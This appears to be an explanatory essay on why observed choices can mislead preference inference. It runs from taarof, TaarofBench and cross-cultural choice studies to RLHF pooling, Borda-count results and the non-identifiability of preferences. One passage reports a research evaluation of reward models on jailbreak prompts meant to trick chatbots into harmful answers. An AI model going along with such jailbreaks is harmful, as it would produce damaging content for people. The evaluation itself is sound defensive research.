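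The dictator game helps to separate kindness from fear of refusal, which repeating the ultimatum game could not do. It has the same rules as the ultimatum game, except that the responder can't refuse the offer. Among the Orma, a herding people in Kenya, average offers were 70 per cent of what they had been in the ultimatum game, compared with 60 per cent among the Hadza and 86 per cent among the Tsimane.

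The Orma also interpreted a public-goods game through one of their own customs. In the game, four people each receive some money and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so players get back only half of each coin they contribute, and a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Orma players at once likened the game to a *harambee*, a collection that households make when their community decides to build something such as a road or a school. They called it "the harambee game", contributed 58 per cent of their money on average, and gave everything in a quarter of cases.

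This is better evidence about meaning than the Au and Gnau refusals because the players made the comparison themselves. Nobody could have inferred the custom from the average contribution, since Chilean townspeople also gave 58 per cent in a similar game. The differences between players are more informative. Henrich and colleagues looked for effects of wealth within single societies in twelve sets of results and found one only here, where richer men contributed more. That would make sense if better-off households are expected to give more to a harambee. An observer who didn't know the custom might conclude instead that wealth makes Orma men generous.

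Some of the other parallels with daily life are weaker than they look. The Aché of Paraguay share meat equally, and 79 per cent of Aché proposers offered 40 or 50 per cent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues suggest that these proposers may have seen themselves as dividing meat. But the researcher who ran the game there had explained it by comparing it to how the Aché share the fat of hunted animals.

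### Declining coffee in Iran

The polite tea village has a close counterpart in *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often don't mean what they say. Guests decline offers, hosts repeat them, and people play down compliments while the other person insists. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

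*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a test of this custom. It has 450 short role-play scenarios, each with a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark. The researchers took the expected replies from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed every scenario. Taarof is expected in about 70 per cent of the scenarios and would be out of place in the rest.

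The expected reply depends heavily on who is speaking to whom. An employee whose boss offers him coffee should decline at first. A chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept, since declining could seem disrespectful. A refusal from the chief executive would therefore be better evidence of what he or she wants than the employee's first refusal, because politeness would be an unlikely reason for it.

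Sadr and colleagues gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learned the language from their families in another country) and 11 people with no Iranian background. They gave the full set to five language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a variant of that Llama model with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the expected one and agreed with human judges on 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

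| Who replied | Expected reply given where taarof is called for | Expected reply given where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The non-Iranians did well only when plain speech was appropriate. In one scenario, a guest has declined chocolate a couple of times because she is full, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." She is expected to accept out of respect, even if she doesn't intend to eat it. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" Accepting can be as much a ritual as refusing, so a traveller who recorded only that the guest took the chocolate would misjudge what she wanted.

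The models showed much the same pattern. All five date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. Even these models could handle taarof better than their English scores indicated. When Sadr and colleagues presented the scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points.

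Replies that were polite by general standards often failed to follow the custom. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. The classifier would count a passenger as polite for thanking the taxi driver warmly and getting out without paying. An annotator unfamiliar with taarof might well prefer that reply, and a reward function fitted to such judgements would favour it.

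Some replies matched the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. When a woman in one scenario offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Taarof calls for the same insistence whether a man or a woman offers to pay. Several non-Iranian participants also explained their replies in terms of what men ought to do.

Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 345 scenarios using direct preference optimisation and tested it on the other 105. Its score in scenarios that called for taarof rose from 37 to 79 per cent, close to that of native speakers. However, the training data included replies marked as appropriate or inappropriate. Someone who knew the custom had to make those judgements, because a record of first refusals would not have contained them.

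TaarofBench is strong evidence that the same words can have different meanings in different communities. In taarof, accepting after a first refusal is part of the custom, and people who know the custom mostly agree on when it applies. But some Iranians decline coffee because they don't want any, and Sadr and colleagues did not ask whether participants would have wanted coffee. Each scenario also ends after one reply. The results therefore show what people think they should say, but not how many refusals are ritual.

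### Choosing a pen

Cross-cultural psychologists have looked for a less obvious difference, in how much people use their choices to express themselves. They often asked people what they liked before watching them choose, which gives their studies an advantage over the ultimatum game and TaarofBench.

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, ran six studies with students in Mumbai and the United States. They first checked that both groups had equally definite tastes. Students rated pictures of 72 everyday objects, such as cups and umbrellas, twice. The Americans gave the same rating both times for 63 per cent of the objects and the Indians for 60 per cent, and both groups took about as long to rate each one. But when the students had to choose one of four objects, the Indians took 4.3 seconds on average and the Americans 3.8.

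In the third study, 30 students from each country rated objects and then said which of four they would take. The Americans picked the one they had rated highest in 73 per cent of cases and the Indians in 63 per cent. In the fourth study, students tried five black gel pens, answered six questions about each, and kept one. Among the Americans, 84 per cent took their highest-rated pen, compared with 62 per cent of the Indians. Assuming that students chose their favourite pen would therefore have been wrong for 16 per cent of the Americans and 38 per cent of the Indians.

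One could describe this with the Boltzmann model by giving the Indian students a lower β, as if they were less reliable at picking what they liked. Savani and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, that they had measured the Indian students' tastes less accurately. The answers to the six questions about each pen were as consistent with one another in India as in America, and the Indian students distinguished more sharply between the pens.

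The researchers also tested whether the Indian students might have thought it greedy to take the most valuable pen in return for ten minutes' work. They asked another 102 Indian students to estimate what each pen cost and how much they liked it. Of these students, 67 per cent took their favourite. Liking predicted which pen a student took but estimated cost did not, so at least this form of politeness was not the cause.

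Savani and colleagues' own explanation is that the two settings have different ideas of what it is to act well. Middle-class Americans learn to act on their own preferences, whereas middle-class Indians learn to attend to what others expect, which can mean holding their own preferences back. Two further studies fit this account. When an experimenter took away the pen a student had just chosen and handed over another, American students liked the replacement less than students liked the same pen when they had chosen it. Indian students liked it equally well in both cases. The same thing happened when the experimenter simply said, "Here, I choose this pen for you." (In the first of these two studies, a clerical error gave the Americans a seven-point scale and the Indians a four-point one, which the researchers had to convert.)

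These results show that a choice can be weaker evidence of a preference in one place than in another. They don't show what, if anything, the Indian students' choices expressed instead. A visitor who knows the convention in the polite tea village can say what a refusal means, but nobody knows of a similar convention for interpreting a student's choice of her second-favourite pen.

*When norms loom larger than the self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the same lead author, complicates the explanation. It found that Americans and Indians both expected most people to disapprove of someone who chose mainly by personal preference, but differed in how strongly such norms affected them. According to a summary from NTU (2017), a university in Singapore, the researchers told some participants that following one's own preferences was normal and others that taking social factors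 into account was normal. What they were told influenced the Indians' choices more than the Americans'.

If the Indian students were merely less reliable choosers, what they had just heard about other people's standards should not have mattered. So the follow-up makes a lower β a less plausible explanation. It also makes different meanings less plausible, because if two groups recognise the same norm but one cares more about keeping it, they differ in what they want rather than in what the choice means to them.

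Another experiment with pens leaves the same ambiguity. *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?* (Markus and Schwartz, 2010) describes how Kim and Markus let airport travellers choose one of five pens as a gift. When four pens were one colour and the fifth another, 78 per cent of European Americans took the odd one out, compared with 31 per cent of East Asians. When the colours were split three and two, 72 per cent of European Americans and 15 per cent of East Asians took the rarer colour.

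Markus and Schwartz suggest that the Americans may have been communicating a preference for uniqueness and the East Asians a preference for being like others, though they accept that such simple choices can be interpreted in several ways. Someone picking at random would take the single odd pen 20 per cent of the time and one of the two rarer pens 40 per cent of the time. Compared with these rates, the East Asian travellers avoided the rarer colour only when there were two pens of it. The idea that it is rude to take the last one therefore doesn't fully explain the choices, since courtesy to the next traveller should have made people avoid the single pen most.

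### Accepting a gift in America

The same questions arise within the United States. *When choice does not equal freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2011) compared working-class and middle-class Americans, using education as a measure of class. It followed up experiments by Stephens, Markus and Townsend (2007), in which working-class participants chose things that made them similar to other people and middle-class participants chose things that made them different.

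In the first of the 2011 studies, 89 white adults filled in a survey, and the experimenter then held out a pen as a thank-you gift. She said they could take it or look at the other options in a drawer. Of those without a four-year college degree, 75 per cent took the offered pen, compared with 52 per cent of those with a degree. The researchers had checked beforehand that people in both groups found the pens equally likeable. A program that recorded "took this pen, did not look at the others" could easily infer that working-class people especially liked it.

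The meaning of accepting the pen is less clear. Stephens and colleagues say that working-class participants may have been considering the experimenter's point of view, showing respect to someone of higher status, or trying not to be a burden. The first two might count as messages to the experimenter, but not wanting to be a burden is a preference, and taking the pen satisfies it. People who reported less choice at work were also more likely to accept, which partly accounted for the class difference, though the statistical support for this was weak.

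A general dislike of choosing doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked 787 white undergraduates for words they associated with choice, both working-class and middle-class students gave many more positive words than negative ones. Negative words made up 19 per cent of working-class students' answers and 14 per cent of middle-class students'.

In the last study, 65 white women at a state university each watched another woman, who was working with the researchers, try on a shirt. In some sessions she chose the shirt, and in others the experimenter gave her one. Working-class participants liked the shirt more when the experimenter had given it to her. Middle-class participants tended to like it more when she had chosen it, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

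The participants rated a shirt rather than choosing one, so this looks more like a difference in what people like than in how they express it, if both groups used the rating scale in the same way. They distinguished "a shirt she chose" from "a shirt she accepted", just as a polite guest distinguishes "the last apple" from "one of two apples". A researcher who described both as just "the shirt" would have missed what the participants were responding to.

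Consistent with the earlier work, *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) reports that working-class people are more sensitive to others' choices. It examined what people choose when their own preferences conflict with those of others. Still, much of this research comes from one circle of psychologists. Hazel Markus co-wrote the 2008 paper on India, the airport study and both papers on class. Savani and colleagues obtained their main result twice, first with pictures and then with real pens, but the samples were small, with 109 people in the study of real pens, 89 in the gift study and 65 in the shirt study. Large independent replications would do more to settle the question than further studies of the same size.

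### How strong is the case?

Taarof shows that real communities can attach different meanings to the same choice, but it is much less clear how common such differences are. The Orma players' own comparison with a harambee is good evidence for one game in one society. The Au and Gnau refusals could reflect different meanings or different wants, and the research on culture and class points, if anything, towards different wants. None of these researchers measured, in the same people, what each person wanted, what she did, and what her neighbours took it to mean. Sadr and colleagues know the convention but not what people wanted. Savani and colleagues have evidence of people's wants, but they know of no convention that would explain the choices.

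Even where there is good evidence of a difference, the difference rarely follows national borders. Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to urban middle-class students choosing everyday consumer goods, and say these conclusions don't extend to all Indians or all North Americans. The papers on class report differences among white Americans. Markus and Schwartz describe an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper with English-speaking children aged seven to nine in the San Francisco Bay Area. Children of European American parents solved the most word puzzles when they had picked the type of puzzle themselves, while children whose parents came from East Asia solved the most when they believed their mothers had picked it.

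The fifteen-society study has clearer examples because some of its groups lived side by side. In one part of Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua often meet and intermarry. The researchers paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. Yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was their village. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average and those in the smaller camps 27 per cent, although people move freely between camps.

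Communities can also be more alike than one would expect. The neighbouring Au and Gnau can't understand each other's languages, but they played the ultimatum game in the same unusual way. Sadr and colleagues point out that initially refusing a gift, which outsiders may think of as typically Persian, is also part of Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette.

Across all the ultimatum games, a person's society also accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. A developer who replaced one worldwide choice model with a separate model for each country would still pool people who follow different conventions. An "Iranian" model that treated first refusals as ritual would correctly interpret the employee who refuses his boss's coffee, but it would misread the chief executive who declines his employee's tea. It would also be unreliable for heritage speakers, who gave the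 expected reply only 60 per cent of the time.

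## What does a system learn when it pools people who mean different things?

Suppose a company asks people to write a short poem and then compare two chatbot replies. Reply A praises the poem and reply B lists its faults. Sixty per cent of the comparisons come from a larger community, where people mark A as better with probability 0.8, and the rest come from a smaller one, where they do so with probability 0.2. The company doesn't record who made which comparison, so it sees only that A wins 56 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56).

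In the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in reward into probabilities, a win rate of 0.56 means A's reward is higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The larger community's comparisons alone would have given a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

People in the smaller community might mark A so rarely because they dislike praise from a chatbot as much as the larger community enjoys it. Or they might enjoy it just as much but think it immodest to say that praise of their own poem was the better reply. The program works only from the marks, so it fits a gap of 0.24 in both cases.

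The company should respond differently, though. If the smaller community dislikes praise and the company has to serve everyone with one model, it needs a compromise. The average of the two communities' true gaps, weighted by size, is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28, so the fitted gap of 0.24 is close to a fair compromise. If people in the smaller community are being modest, everyone's true gap is 1.39, so no compromise is needed and the company should reverse that community's marks before fitting. If the modest community had supplied 60 per cent of the comparisons instead of 40, A would have won only 44 per cent of the time. The program would have fitted a gap of −0.24, which implies that people would rather hear about their faults, although both communities prefer praise.

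Training can magnify such an error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that even a small gap in reward can change a model's behaviour a lot if the developer trains hard enough on it. Developers use the variant of the Boltzmann model that starts from a default. If the language model was equally likely to give either reply before this training and β is 10, it will praise 92 per cent of poems when the gap is 0.24 and 8 per cent when the gap is −0.24.

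### Borda count

With more than two options, pooling can also change their order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that whatever hidden context affects the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Hidden context here includes an annotator's identity, her instructions and her random lapses.

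An option's Borda count is its average win rate against all the options in the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b, and the sum runs over every option b. An option's comparison with itself counts as a half.

The fit follows this rule because the program adjusts each option's reward until its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. If an option wins more comparisons in total than its current reward predicts, raising the reward improves the fit, and if it wins fewer, lowering the reward does. Since predicted wins rise with reward, an option with more actual wins must end up with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this matching condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, so it is much older than RLHF.

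The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward function that can give each option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a three-option example that the resulting order can differ from the order of average utility, even when each person always picks the option worth more to her.

| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
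| Worth to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average worth | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Option a beats each of the other two options, b and c, 60 per cent of the time, and b beats c 90 per cent of the time. In every pair, the majority picks the option with the higher average worth, so the majority is not outvoting people with more at stake. Yet solving the Bradley–Terry equations for these win rates ranks b first, with rewards of about 1.17 for b, 1.03 for a and 0 for c.

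| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

The fitted rewards rank b above a, even though a wins more often when the two are compared directly. No single set of rewards can match all three win rates, so the program matches each option's total instead, and b's total is higher because it beats c so often.

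Borda count can be a reasonable way to combine people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable options over options that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example where this does harm. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of the customers who rate its answers come from high-income families. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The few students who need them lose much more than the others gain. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because it would cater to the most extreme people.

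### When everyone's favourite loses

The debate over Borda count usually assumes that each mark shows what the annotator wants. Without that assumption, pooling can also put a reply that everyone likes best in second place. Suppose the company adds a third reply to the poem experiment, so that one is full of praise, one is mixed, and one is harsh and only lists faults. Everyone in both communities likes the praise best, then the mixed reply, then the harsh one. The larger community, with 60 per cent of the comparisons, marks them in that order. People in the smaller community won't mark praise of their own work as better than either of the other replies, but they do mark the mixed reply as better than the harsh one. To keep the sums simple, assume that nobody makes mistakes.

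| Reply | What everyone wants | Larger community's marks | Smaller community's marks | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 0.57 |
| Mixed | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 0.63 |
| Harsh | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 0.30 |

The company would train its chatbot to give mixed reviews to people who all wanted praise. The pooled ranking, with mixed reviews first, praise second and harsh reviews last, matches neither anyone's wishes nor anyone's marks. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on moral judgements about humanitarian aid, likewise warns that one reward fitted to judgements from many cultures "could return a rule none of them holds".

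The harm the convention does depends on how many people follow it. If the modest community had supplied less than a third of the comparisons, praise would still have come first.

The order also depends on how often the company shows people each reply. In the example, each reply appears equally often. If harsh replies made up less than a fifth of those sampled for comparison, the mixed reply would have fewer easy wins against them, and praise would come first even though nobody's tastes or manners had changed.

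Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied this sensitivity using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 questions, then calculated how pooled comparisons would rank those answers. By changing how often each answer came up for comparison, they could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues stress that more data wouldn't remove this dependence.

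For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the pooled ranking put the third of the four answers first, although it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The estimates take people's answers at face value, so they measure how often pooling distorts a compromise between groups but not how often it gets one group's preferences wrong.

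### Flagging disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a way to find out where hidden context matters. It gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. One version fits an average and a spread for each answer, while another fits probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Both choose ranges so that random draws from them would reproduce the recorded comparisons. An answer that some annotators favour and others reject should get a wide range.

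They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators had judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Pooling the two sets creates hidden context, because the program isn't told which standard lies behind a given comparison. The test was partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They did this because most questions in the original harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so a program could have inferred the standard from the question. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

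The method did detect the conflict. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in reward that came from differences between the answers, with hidden context accounting for the rest. For the version with an average and a spread, the share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the pooled labels. For the version with ten scores, the corresponding shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

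They then tested the reward functions on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful one, and they counted how often the harmful answer got the higher reward. For ordinary requests, they measured how often each reward function gave the higher reward to the answer people judged more helpful.

| Labels and method | Harmful answer scores higher | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
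|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled, average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Pooled, ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Fitting a range made the results slightly worse when the researchers used only its average. The results improved when they judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, which penalises answers that annotators disagree about. However, this lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two percentage points compared with the standard method.

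The researchers knew why the labels conflicted because they had created the conflict. A company that ran the same method on the three poem replies might learn that praise was contested, but not whether the smaller community disliked it or was being modest. Judging replies by the low end of the range would then steer the chatbot away from praise. This caution is sensible if 40 per cent of people dislike praise, but it makes the error worse if they like praise and are hiding it.

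With only the original two replies, the method couldn't establish that people disagreed. In the version with an average and a spread, a win rate of 56 per cent could come from a gap of 0.15 between the averages and a combined spread of 1, or from a gap of 1.5 and a combined spread of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to read the answers that the method flags. A reader who knew the smaller community might recognise its modesty, but she would be drawing on her own knowledge rather than on the comparisons.

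### Recording who made each comparison

The company threw away information when it didn't record who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across types of people as the goal for a single model that has to serve everyone. Their Proposition 5.1 covers any population with at least two options and two types of people, where each type's probability of choosing an option changes smoothly with its reward. They prove that no algorithm can learn from anonymous comparisons how the options in such a population rank by average reward.

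One of their examples has the same win rate as the poem experiment. In it, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer one reply, with a reward gap of 0.5, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive, with a gap of −10.5. That reply wins 56 per cent of the time, although its average reward is 0.60 lower than the other reply's. In the poem experiment, if the smaller community really dislikes praise, reply A also wins 56 per cent of the time, but its average reward is 0.28 higher. An algorithm given only the 56 per cent win rate has to give the same answer for both populations, so it must be wrong about which reply has the higher average reward in one of them.

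The simplest of their proofs dilutes a population with people who don't care which option they get, until the original people make up only one in a hundred. If the original people also care a hundred times as much as before, the average reward of every option is unchanged, but 99 per cent of the comparisons are now coin tosses. With one original person in a thousand who cares a thousand times as much, the comparisons are even closer to pure chance. An algorithm that could learn the average ranking from a fixed amount of data would have to succeed with this population and also with one that had the opposite ranking, whose comparisons would look like coin tosses too. It can't return both rankings from the same data, so it does no better than guessing.

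Shirali and colleagues show that the company can estimate how much people differ with a little extra information, namely a record of when two comparisons came from the same person. Suppose each person judges two similar pairs of replies. In the poem experiment, someone picks praise both times with probability 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.40. In the population where a few people take offence, the probability is 0.35. If everyone were alike and picked praise with probability 0.56, it would be 0.31. The company can therefore use linked comparisons to distinguish populations with the same overall win rate.

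Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward function. In their simulation of three types of user who wanted different replies, the uncorrected method favoured replies in the middle, while the corrected one moved towards the replies with the highest average reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports Qin and colleagues' related finding that comparisons of two answers can't reveal hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more are necessary. A ranking of three also records several judgements by one person.

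Another remedy, which needs more labelling, is to have every type of person judge every pair, then train only on the pairs where all of them agree. These unanimous cases are enough to recover the average reward because, under the Bradley–Terry model, how often everyone agrees on one answer rather than the other depends on the sum of their reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The fitted reward agreed with the true average in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary pooling. They also proved that with more than three types, any method of this direct kind that reliably finds the best model for the average has to discard every case of disagreement, which wastes a lot of data.

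With these remedies, the company learns more about who disagrees, but it still treats each person's choices as a guide to her own reward. If the smaller community is modest, the result is the same 0.40 as if its members disliked praise. Training on unanimous cases doesn't help either. If one judge comes from each community, both choose praise with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and both choose the list of faults with the same probability, so the method would rate the two replies as equally good on average. That is the right answer for two groups of equal weight if the smaller community dislikes praise, but if it is modest, everyone prefers praise by 1.39. Shirali and colleagues caution against treating a model trained this way as representing what the population collectively wants.

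### Does disagreement average out?

Developers who pool comparisons can reply that individual quirks cancel out given enough data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies this as an assumption of the standard method, which treats combining annotators' conflicting answers as a way to recover the true signal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is correct under certain conditions. Suppose hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's worth, drawn from the same distribution for every option. Then, apart from some unusual distributions, the fitted reward ranks the options by their average worth. Passing moods and careless clicks may come close to meeting these conditions, but a convention doesn't, because it shifts the same people's choices in the same direction whenever a particular kind of answer appears. Modest people, for example, mark down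 praise every time, while the convention leaves their view of other replies unchanged.

As in the example of refused tea, more data makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, the standard error on a win rate of 56 per cent is about 5 percentage points. With a million, it is 0.05 percentage points, but the estimated gap converges to 0.24 rather than 1.39. The Borda result describes the limit of infinite data, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) states when it applies the theorem to comparisons from a crowd.

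Pooling keeps the order of any two options that everyone marks the same way. If everyone marks one answer above another, the first also does at least as well against every other answer, so its Borda count is higher. But this requires unanimous marks, and in the example with three replies, people's marks differed even though they agreed about what they wanted. Besides noise, disagreement in the marks can come from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or real differences in values, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026).

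Recent reviews no longer treat pooling as a neutral way to reduce error. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe the training objective as a hidden ballot box that turns many people's judgements into one policy. They suggest that the formula developers use to combine comparisons may be part of why chatbots give safe, average answers, even without deliberate safety training. They also discuss newer training objectives that imitate other voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule openly.

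A different rule can help in some cases. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit a reward. This ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example with three replies, praise beats both others 60 to 40 and comes first. But if the modest community made up 60 per cent of the annotators, praise would lose to both and come last, although everyone would still like it best.

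Voting theorists study ballots that don't match what voters want, but mainly as cases of strategic voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the model. The modest poet isn't trying to influence anything, and people who share her manners would understand her. A developer who chooses a voting rule is deciding how to weigh people who disagree, but needs evidence about what the two communities' marks mean to find out whether they disagree about praise at all.

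## Can behaviour alone separate a difference in meaning from a difference in values?

The company in the poem experiment still doesn't know whether the smaller community dislikes praise or is being modest. A few lines of algebra show that if the comparisons are all of the same kind, neither collecting more of them nor using a better algorithm can favour one explanation over the other.

### Opposite wants, identical marks

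People in the smaller community mark praise as the better reply with probability 0.2. Suppose they dislike praise, so its reward is 1.39 lower than the reward for the list of faults, and they mark the reply they prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives σ(−1.39), or 0.2. Now suppose they like praise, so its reward is 1.39 higher, but they mark the reply they like less. The probability that they mark praise is then the same as the probability that people with the same tastes who mark the reply they prefer would mark the faults, which is also σ(−1.39).

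The same thing happens with any number of options. Someone who marks in reverse follows the Boltzmann model with a negative rationality parameter, so she is most likely to pick what she values least. If we reverse the sign of her reward function as well, the two changes cancel:

exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)) = exp((−β) · (−r(c))) / Σ exp((−β) · (−r(c′)))

The left side describes a person with reward function r whose choices mean what they appear to mean, and the right side describes a person with the opposite reward function whose choices mean the opposite. Whatever the choice set, the first person is as likely as the second to choose any given option.

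Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one of them. If dislike and modesty predict the same choices equally well, and the company starts out thinking dislike is three times as likely, it will still think so after a million comparisons.

Total reversal is an extreme case, since modest poets probably mark plainly on other subjects, but the difficulty is more general. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an act c depends on r(ψ(c)), where the grounding function ψ maps the act to the outcome it stands for and r gives that outcome's reward. Unlimited comparisons can reveal at most this combined score for each act. If the company assumes a different ψ that still gives each act its own outcome, it can always reassign the rewards so that every act keeps its score. Choices alone therefore can't separate each community's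 reward function from its grounding function.

Whether the difference is in meaning or in values matters when a company has to decide which reply to give a poet, but not when it only wants to predict the next mark, because both explanations predict the same marks.

### One choice with a known meaning

Suppose each poet can also save one of the two replies privately, and the company knows that people save the reply they like. Each poet will save the praise with probability 0.2 if the poets dislike praise by 1.39, and with probability 0.8 if they like it by 1.39. Starting from even odds, one saved piece of praise makes modesty four times as likely as dislike, and three make it 64 times as likely. A few private saves can therefore separate the two explanations, which even a million marks could not do. The third offer in the polite tea village separates the explanations there in the same way.

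The known choice has to follow the same convention as the unclear ones. If the company checked its annotators by asking which of two bus times was correct, modest poets would mark the right one, and the company might wrongly conclude that their marks on poems directly showed their preferences too. The company also needs some evidence that modesty doesn't affect which replies people save. Researchers call items with a known interpretation "anchors", and some methods use them to learn whether to take each annotator's marks at face value or reverse them.

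### Planners and rewards

People misjudge, forget and give in to temptation, so to infer their real preferences, a learner must also work out how those preferences turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could infer both at once. They call the link between preferences and behaviour a *planner*, a rule that takes a reward function and returns what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. It could also include a convention such as declining the first offer, although they write about irrationality rather than manners.

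They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the problem has no unique solution. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Three solutions are especially simple, and the table shows how each applies to a guest who declines tea twice and then accepts.

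| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever scores highest at that moment | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to decline twice and then accept, for its own sake |
| Anti-rational: does whatever scores lowest | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and does it anyway |
| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |

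A local would say that she wants tea and doesn't want to look greedy. All four accounts fit her behaviour perfectly, but they would lead an assistant to treat her very differently. If it adopted the anti-rational account, for example, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she normally does.

When explanations fit equally well, the usual practice is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for any pair that fits the guest's behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three pairs in the table are close to this minimum because each needs only a line or two of code beyond that description.

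The intended explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their choices would have to include that difference.

Simplicity also can't rule out the exact opposite of the intended explanation. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, they still fit it after the reward function and the planner's input are both negated, which adds only two minus signs to the code. On this account the guest dislikes tea, enjoys looking greedy and acts against both preferences. The poets' marks raised the same problem, but here it applies to everything a person does.

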